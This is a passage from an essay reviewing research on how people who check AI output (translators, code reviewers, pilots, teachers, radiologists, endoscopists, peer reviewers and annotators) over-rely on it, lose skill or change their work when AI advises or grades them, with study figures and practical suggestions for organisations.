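The strongest evidence for showing people earlier judgments comes from translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied 18 professional translators who rate machine translations for Google by marking each error's type and severity. The translators marked news translations from scratch and also reviewed translations that already had marks, which they could keep, change, delete or add to. The earlier marks were their own, another translator's or a machine's, and nobody told them which.

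For every 100 earlier marks, the translators did the following (the first figure is for Chinese–English, the second for English–German):

| | Their own marks | Another translator's | A machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| Added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

The annotators left fewer than half of the AI's marks unchanged, so they were clearly not just approving what they saw. Even when checking their own work, they added 30 to 41 new marks per 100. A single pass evidently misses many errors, and most of the benefit came from finding them.

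The machines' marks don't seem to have stopped translators from looking for errors elsewhere either. Working from scratch, translators marked about 2.7 times as many errors as the machines did. When they started from the machines' marks, they finished with roughly 2.5 times as many errors as the machines in Chinese–English and 2.8 times as many in English–German, counting those they kept, changed and added.

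Translation errors have no answer key, so Riley and colleagues measured quality by how often marks from separate sets of translators led to the same verdict on which of two translations was better. Agreement rose from about 57% to 65% for English–German, and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English, when both sets of translators had reviewed human marks. Translators who started from machine marks also came closer to the reviewed human marks than those who worked from scratch, in every comparison except one tie. The reviewed human marks did not start from machine marks, so this result is much less open to the circularity in GPT-4's scores. Reviewing machine marks also took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

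The researchers tested for excessive trust by adding false marks to one document in each language pair. Each false mark labelled a word or two as a major error where no translator had found a fault. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few translators kept far more than the rest, including one who kept 79%. A company could also plant false marks to find reviewers who trust earlier work too much.

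The New York annotators mostly accepted the suggestions they saw. These translators may have resisted theirs because they were professionals at a familiar task and because the machine had obviously left many errors for them to find. Riley and colleagues caution that less experienced raters or a weaker machine might produce worse results.

### AI critiques for people who rate model outputs

Raters may see an AI's criticism of an answer instead of a suggested label. A criticism gives them something specific to check, but a false one can make them mark down good work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied both effects with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code. Contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of it, partly by whether each critique caught the bug. CriticGPT learned from those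 rankings.

To test whether CriticGPT helped people, the researchers gave contractors reviews pre-filled with its comments. The contractors often deleted comments but added their own less often. Their reviews covered serious problems more fully than those of unassisted contractors, though no more fully than CriticGPT's alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than unassisted ones.

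McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with access to the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Other contractors, who rechecked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, did so in 6% of cases. This is a promising way to find overlooked errors, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring bugs, but according to OpenAI's web summary, 63% is how often they preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could remove some human biases from the labels while introducing consistent new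 ones.

OpenAI has since made AI review routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI now writes more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. She also named developers' over-reliance on the reviewer as a risk. The share of positive reactions doesn't measure how many bugs developers overlook because the AI didn't mention them.

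*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) included that second question in an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted faults. Developers who worked alone reported an average of 7.7 issues per review. Those who started from a GPT-4 review reported 11.8, but 7.1 of these came from GPT-4, leaving 4.7 of their own. Some of this drop is expected, because GPT-4 had already listed issues that they would have found. But the assisted reviews together covered only 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unassisted ones, and the typical review in both groups identified half of the planted faults. GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of those faults, so the developers added few, and they didn't save time.

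GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the faults. Tufano and colleagues simulated a much better tool by giving some developers a review that listed every planted fault. Those developers reported nearly all of the faults, but their comments still covered only 407 lines. A better critic may therefore help people catch more faults while they continue to look mainly at the places it flags. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the developer has finished.

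A similar narrowing may affect overall ratings. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only an illustration, because it involves one paper and the two groups were made up of different people.

Newer AI critics still make false claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer, but only 82% to 86% of their points were correct, compared with 92% of the human's. If a rater accepted every point the AI reviewers made, about one in six would be false.

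Raters do reject some false claims. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's verdicts on teaching videos, then had experts check the verdicts. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They revised only 21% of their own 312 ratings on items with planted errors, and about a sixth of those revisions (roughly 11) went in the wrong direction. The planted errors therefore had little effect on the experts' ratings, even though the experts failed to object to more than half of the errors.

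### Evidence without the verdict

How much a rater benefits depends on which parts of the AI's work she sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people on Prolific whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, well above the 75.1% that individual people managed. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the rest and tested nine kinds of help for people judging these 280. Three of the ten groups show the main pattern:

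| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict cut the catch rate (the column for when the AI was wrong) by about 16 points. Showing only the evidence didn't lower the catch rate, and it still helped when the AI was right. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

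If these rates held for other sentences, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict would almost never be the best option. Raters would label more accurately with evidence alone until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above that, they would do better with the reasoning and verdict, but above about 76%, the AI's own label would be more accurate than theirs. This extrapolates from hard sentences to easier ones, but it fits the researchers' finding that where the AI was more confident, some fuller kinds of help beat evidence alone, and the AI by itself beat both.

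Combining the AI's confident labels with majority votes by unassisted people gave 89.3% accuracy, and showing those people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. Some of that increase may have come from practice, because the evidence group included people from earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which could make the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new sentences.

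Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters working without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong, a barely significant difference. Raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Beck's bonus may have failed because it was smaller and available only to the top tenth, but this one was generous and any careful rater could hope to earn it.

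The benefits also faded as people gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool reached 74.1% accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A company that shows AI output to its raters should therefore have some of them work without it, and compare the two groups again as raters improve.

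## Relying on professionals to catch the AI's errors

Organisations that use AI to read scans, grade schoolwork or predict how employees will perform usually assume that a trained professional will catch its mistakes. Researchers first tested this assumption in aviation, where automated systems took over much of the pilot's monitoring decades before language models existed.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

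In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in flight simulators and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the system didn't report it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

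Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 compared with 83.7), because the aid helped them with the 88 events it got right. An automated aid can therefore raise total accuracy while making people much worse at catching its errors.

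On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire alert, despite a reminder about five other indicators. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable.

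Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member didn't significantly reduce either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must verify. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This is probably because an instruction gives people an obvious moment to check, whereas catching an unannounced event requires watching the gauges all the time.

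### Teachers who review a wrong grade

Most overseers of AI do work that is more like grading than flying. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a wrong score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of its five elements correct, which deserved an 8. Others saw one with a single correct element, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. A checklist marked each element as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right score with simple arithmetic.

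The researchers measured the gap between the score each teacher gave and the score the work deserved:

| Original score | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh scores, the AI label widened the gap by 22%. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. If every teacher had either left the harsh score unchanged or corrected it fully, the average gaps would mean that 46% left a colleague's score unchanged and 53% left the AI's. Most of the gap therefore appeared under both labels. Anchoring on the 5 may explain much of it, but the experiment can't show how much because no group graded the work without seeing a score.

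For lenient scores, the label made no detectable difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, although a model that combined both scenarios did find that the label's effect differed significantly between them. Under either label, teachers' gaps were larger for lenient scores than for harsh ones, so they weren't better at correcting lenient scores.

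To explain the extra gap for harsh scores, Goulas and colleagues examined how teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of that extra gap and perceived responsibility for about 47%, but the two overlap, so they can't be added together. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit.

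This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with another of the study's results. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the score was harsh. They gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated its source as competent to justify her decision. An experiment that varied the AI's stated track record would test the explanation better.

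The extra deference to harsh AI scores appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among the others, although some of these differences could be due to chance. An employer should at least not assume that the staff most comfortable with AI will be the best at checking it. The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Even so, like Skitka's students, they deferred to a system they had doubts about, so surveying how much reviewers trust an AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its errors.

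### What mammogram readers miss when the AI marks nothing

Unlike the teachers, who had all the evidence in a short list, people who read mammograms have to search for it, and AI can change where they look. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with commercial AI software that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on almost half, missing the cancer in 14 and marking regions as suspicious in 14 healthy ones.

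When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection, unless the readers skipped the places where the cancers were. They may also have looked at a lesion and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

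With AI, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it, although each fixation was slightly shorter. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan that six of the ten readers flagged without AI. Only two flagged it with AI, even though the software had marked it in three places. The marks had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

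Automation bias would explain the missed cancers, but so might a higher threshold for flagging any case. With AI, the readers flagged fewer of the cancers that the software missed and fewer of the healthy cases that it marked (61%, down from 79%). Every reader worked without AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of reading the cases a second time. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' visual search changed only when the software was wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply less thorough in the second round.

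The readers had little experience with AI, and the software made far more mistakes than it would in ordinary screening, so the exact figures may not carry over to clinics, but they are enough for a rough estimate. If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers' catch rate on those 10 falls by 32 points, readers will miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise their catch rate on the other 90 by about 3.6 points.

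*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI marks the right place, but is dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts this eye-tracking study with another published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

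Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by AI errors. Imaging Technology News (2023) described an earlier study in which wrong AI advice impaired mammogram readers at every level of expertise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on research in which the AI showed heatmaps of the regions behind its verdict. The heatmaps cut the share of manipulated cases that misled junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20%. Senior radiologists who saw the heatmaps did only slightly better and were still misled in about one case in six.

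Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing the AI's misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. The obvious way to do this is to make the software mark more regions, but that would also take up more of readers' time. They took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

The same concern applies when an AI helps filter out items that nobody will look at again. Researchers reviewing literature often decide from abstracts alone which papers to read in full. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 977 people on this task in three groups: Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. Participants saw AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each person also judged abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one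 or none.

The AI's appraisals consistently swayed decisions in all three groups. Journal prestige had little influence, except that it led people to include some irrelevant abstracts. Whoever reads a wrongly included paper in full will probably notice the mistake, but a wrongly excluded paper usually disappears from the review. A mistaken AI disapproval is therefore likely to do more lasting damage than a mistaken recommendation. A team could guard against this by having a second person screen a sample of the rejected abstracts without AI.

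### When people ignore the advice, or follow it selectively

Other studies find that professionals rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate observations would be, but the radiologists counted it as equally strong.

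Expertise seems to encourage resistance to algorithmic advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A reviewer can give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still miss errors because of that advice. In the earlier example, a reviewer is 70% confident that an answer contains an error, and her confidence should fall to 37% when she learns that the AI has passed it. If she gave the AI's verdict half the proper weight (by halving its effect on the log odds), her confidence would still fall to 54%. If she flags answers only when she is at least 60% sure, she will pass this one, which she would have flagged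 alone. Even an ideal reviewer will sometimes make mistakes by following advice that is usually right, so a lower catch rate on the AI's errors doesn't prove that a reviewer is using the advice irrationally. This doesn't excuse Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were always right.

People also sometimes follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, did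 not find this pattern, so the bias may depend on how alert people are to discrimination.

Professionals can be selective about which AI advice they accept even when no stereotype is involved. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. This is partly reasonable, since agreement with an expert is some evidence that the AI is right. But it means the errors most likely to survive review are those the reviewer was already inclined to make. The catch rate could be high overall but much lower for a particular group of people, so an organisation should measure the two separately.

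The studies reached different results partly because they made different comparisons. The public-sector experiments compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they might find no difference even if both swayed people strongly. The mammogram study compared AI advice with no advice. That comparison is usually more useful to someone designing a pipeline, because the alternative to an AI-assisted reviewer is often a reviewer working alone.

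The effort it takes to check the AI probably also matters. Skitka's students had to look away from a demanding steering task to check an instruction. A mammogram reader can immediately inspect a spot the AI has marked, but an unmarked scan gives her nothing in particular to check. If a pipeline sends reviewers only the items an AI has flagged, they cannot catch anything the AI missed.

### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

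The studies so far tested people while the AI was advising them or soon after. Over the longer term, professionals who get used to AI may become worse at the work itself, and so less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot these growths in late 2021. After that, the centres switched the software on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

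In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age group, sex and reason for referral. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable decline.

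The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall drop therefore came from the five women, who had started with a high rate. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

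The patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that fatigue or a tighter schedule could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

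Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether all the patients examined without AI after its introduction had been randomly assigned to that group. Inspection times would have helped distinguish hurried work or a change of habit from a loss of skill. This matters because a doctor might correct a habit once she learned of it, but would need practice to regain a skill.

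In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, by contrast, doctors' detection rates without AI improved after they began using it. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy* about the study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

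That study was observational, and randomised trials don't support the letter's interpretation. Zhou cites a meta-analysis in which 22 studies with more than 19,000 patients reported on advanced growths and cancers. Doctors using AI found them in 12.7% of patients, compared with 11.5% for doctors without it. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill is still weak, but the Polish result is worrying enough to justify a trial designed to test whether it does.

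The Polish study also reveals a problem with how organisations measure the benefit of AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is about three percentage points higher than the rate in the same centres' unassisted colonoscopies in the same months, but about three points lower than their rate before the AI arrived. Neither difference is statistically clear. If exposure to AI does lower unassisted performance, however, a trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without it will exaggerate the benefit. An organisation can avoid this by recording how its reviewers perform before it introduces the AI, and by using a comparison group that never works with it.

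## Telling people that an AI will grade their work

An AI that only grades people's work gives them no answer to copy or marks to follow, so if they work differently, it must be because they expect the grade. To isolate this effect, an experiment has to give everyone the same task and change only who will judge the result.

For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin asked 208 people on Prolific in November 2024 to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told about half of the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both knew that captions would be graded on how interesting and accurate they were and how much effort they showed. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption from 0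 to 9, regardless of which grader the writer had been told to expect.

| | Expected a graduate student | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Caption length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time, and much of the time saved came from pasting. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as captions with it, so the extra pasting alone would cut the average from 94 seconds to about 88. The researchers treated pasting as a sign that someone had used an outside tool such as a chatbot, but the sign is imperfect. They offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would call any of their captions AI-generated. Of the 29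 people who said it would, 13 had never pasted anything.

The two sets of grades seem to conflict, since the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. They did so because those captions were 22 characters longer. An extra 100 characters went with about one more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT, so the added length should have raised the grades by about 0.22 and 0.11 points. Instead, the students' grades were 0.10 points higher and ChatGPT's were 0.27 points lower. At equal length, the captions written for ChatGPT were about 0.12 points worse by the students' grades and 0.38 points worse by ChatGPT's. In the researchers' fuller analysis, quality at a given length fell by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and its instructions.

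Whether this counts as worse work depends on what the employer wants. Writing more was part of how people responded to the AI grader, and an employer who shared the students' taste would have received captions at least as good as before. The fall in quality at a given length is better evidence that people took less care over each sentence. Pasting doesn't explain this fall, because pasted captions tended to get higher grades.

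### What the bonus rules out

Participants earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph among people with the same kind of grader. Because the bonus depended on rank, beliefs about ChatGPT's leniency can't explain the results. A lenient grader raises everyone's marks, which leaves the bonus just as hard to win. If the bonus had required a fixed grade, such as 7 out of 10, someone who thought ChatGPT was lenient could have put in less effort and still expected to earn it.

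Other beliefs could still explain the difference in quality. Participants may have thought that ChatGPT rewards length, or that rivals writing for ChatGPT wouldn't try very hard. Almog and colleagues suggest that people also care more about impressing a human. Participants rated how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money. Those with a human grader averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the difference in feeling caused the difference in quality.

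A second experiment found that people react less strongly to an AI's verdict. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people carry out production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human, AI or hybrid manager. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet this did not harm workers' motivation or sense of fairness. If annotators react the same way, an AI scorer could mark them too harshly for a long time before anyone objected, so a lack of complaints would not be evidence that the scorer is accurate.

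Captioning resembles oversight only loosely, because overseers look for faults in someone else's work and the captioning task had no faults to find. The results apply most directly to the writing that overseers do, such as critiques of an answer or reasons for a rating. An AI grader might lead them to write longer explanations with less thought in each line. Pasting answers from a chatbot is more worrying, because a reviewer who does this no longer supplies the independent judgment that the company is paying for. A grader built on the same model may also share the chatbot's mistakes and approve them.

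The experiment also compared an AI grader with a human one, so it can't show what happens when a company introduces AI grading where nobody checked the work before. The realistic choice is often between AI grading and no grading. The graduate students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each, while ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. An AI grader might well make people more careful than no grader would.

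### Guessing what an AI assessor values

When people know that an AI will assess them but not how, they rely on their own ideas about what an AI assessment favors. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom applied, or imagined applying, for a job, a college place or a place in a research pool. Participants consistently presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human.

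In one study, people facing a human assessor, an AI assessor or no assessor described how they approach tasks. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, they averaged 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. In exploratory results, they also claimed less creativity, effort and concern for ethical and social matters when the assessor was an AI.

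The effect persisted when something was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes would add up to 10 if someone put them first, and to 18 if someone mixed them evenly with the other four. The median total was 18 for people with a human assessor and 16 for people with an algorithmic one. This modest shift could change which candidates near a cut-off get in.

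Mistaken beliefs about AI seem to cause much of the shift. The shift disappeared when the researchers asked people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. It reversed when the researchers told people they were wrong to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition. It shrank but didn't disappear when applicants were told that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision.

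Raters who are told only that "an AI will check your work" have to make the same kind of guess about what the AI rewards. A rater who thinks it rewards facts and logic might, for example, give too little weight to a cruel tone. Nobody has tested this with raters, and describing oneself is very different from judging an answer. Publishing the scoring criteria should reduce the guesswork, but it may not be enough, since the captioners knew their criteria and still wrote differently for ChatGPT.

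### Private feedback at a scientific conference

AI checks can also improve people's work. The best evidence comes from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the conference's papers to have all, half or none of their reviews receive AI feedback. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group had 22,364.

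An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the system's suggestions. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which were not used in decisions about papers. About one in six of the selected reviews received no feedback, usually because the system found nothing to improve.

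Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of feedback because it leaves out reviews in the feedback group that were already good. But even if nobody revised any of those, the rate across the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group. Among reviewers who revised after receiving feedback, the average increase was 80 words.

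Two AI researchers compared first drafts with revised versions without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. The feedback also made authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5% longer.

Thakkar and colleagues chose the pairs behind the 89% figure from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the figure doesn't describe the typical review. Reviewers as a whole adopted about 18% of suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who judged peer reviews were biased by length, and that bias would favour the revised versions.

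A more serious limitation is that the comparison measured whether reviews were clear and informative, but not whether their criticisms were correct. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a proof fails can follow the advice perfectly by naming the line where she thinks it fails. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the submission, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3. Another reviewer copied the system's sample questions into the review word for word. Both count as adopted suggestions, but it's hard to tell whether either reviewer understood the submission better.

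The researchers told the system to improve reviewers' existing comments and not to add new ideas, so it was not designed to help reviewers find flaws they had missed. It could correct a reviewer's misreading, but it rarely did, because it had to be certain of the error and quote the relevant passage.

Feedback made reviewers slightly more likely to change a score before the authors replied (8.1% compared with 7.5%), but it didn't raise or lower scores on average. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval, estimated from the group sizes, runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the conference chose the right papers, because feedback could change which papers it accepted without changing how many.

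The trial is good evidence for private, optional coaching but weaker evidence for scoring, because no reviewer gained or lost anything by following the advice.

### When others can see who follows the AI

Even without an AI grader, a scorecard can distort people's judgments, for example by showing a human manager how often each person follows the AI. Economists call people's worries about how others see them "image concerns," and two experiments found that these concerns lead people to reject good advice.

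Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through the job platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After giving a first answer for each image, workers saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would review their results, and that the best performers might get a second job at double the pay. A third knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

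The second experiment removed the career stakes. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people on Prolific the same task and a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone then joined a one- to two-minute video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

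| | Use of AI private | Use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork: switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Upwork: final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Prolific: switched to the AI's answer | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Prolific: final accuracy | 80.9% | 78.2% |

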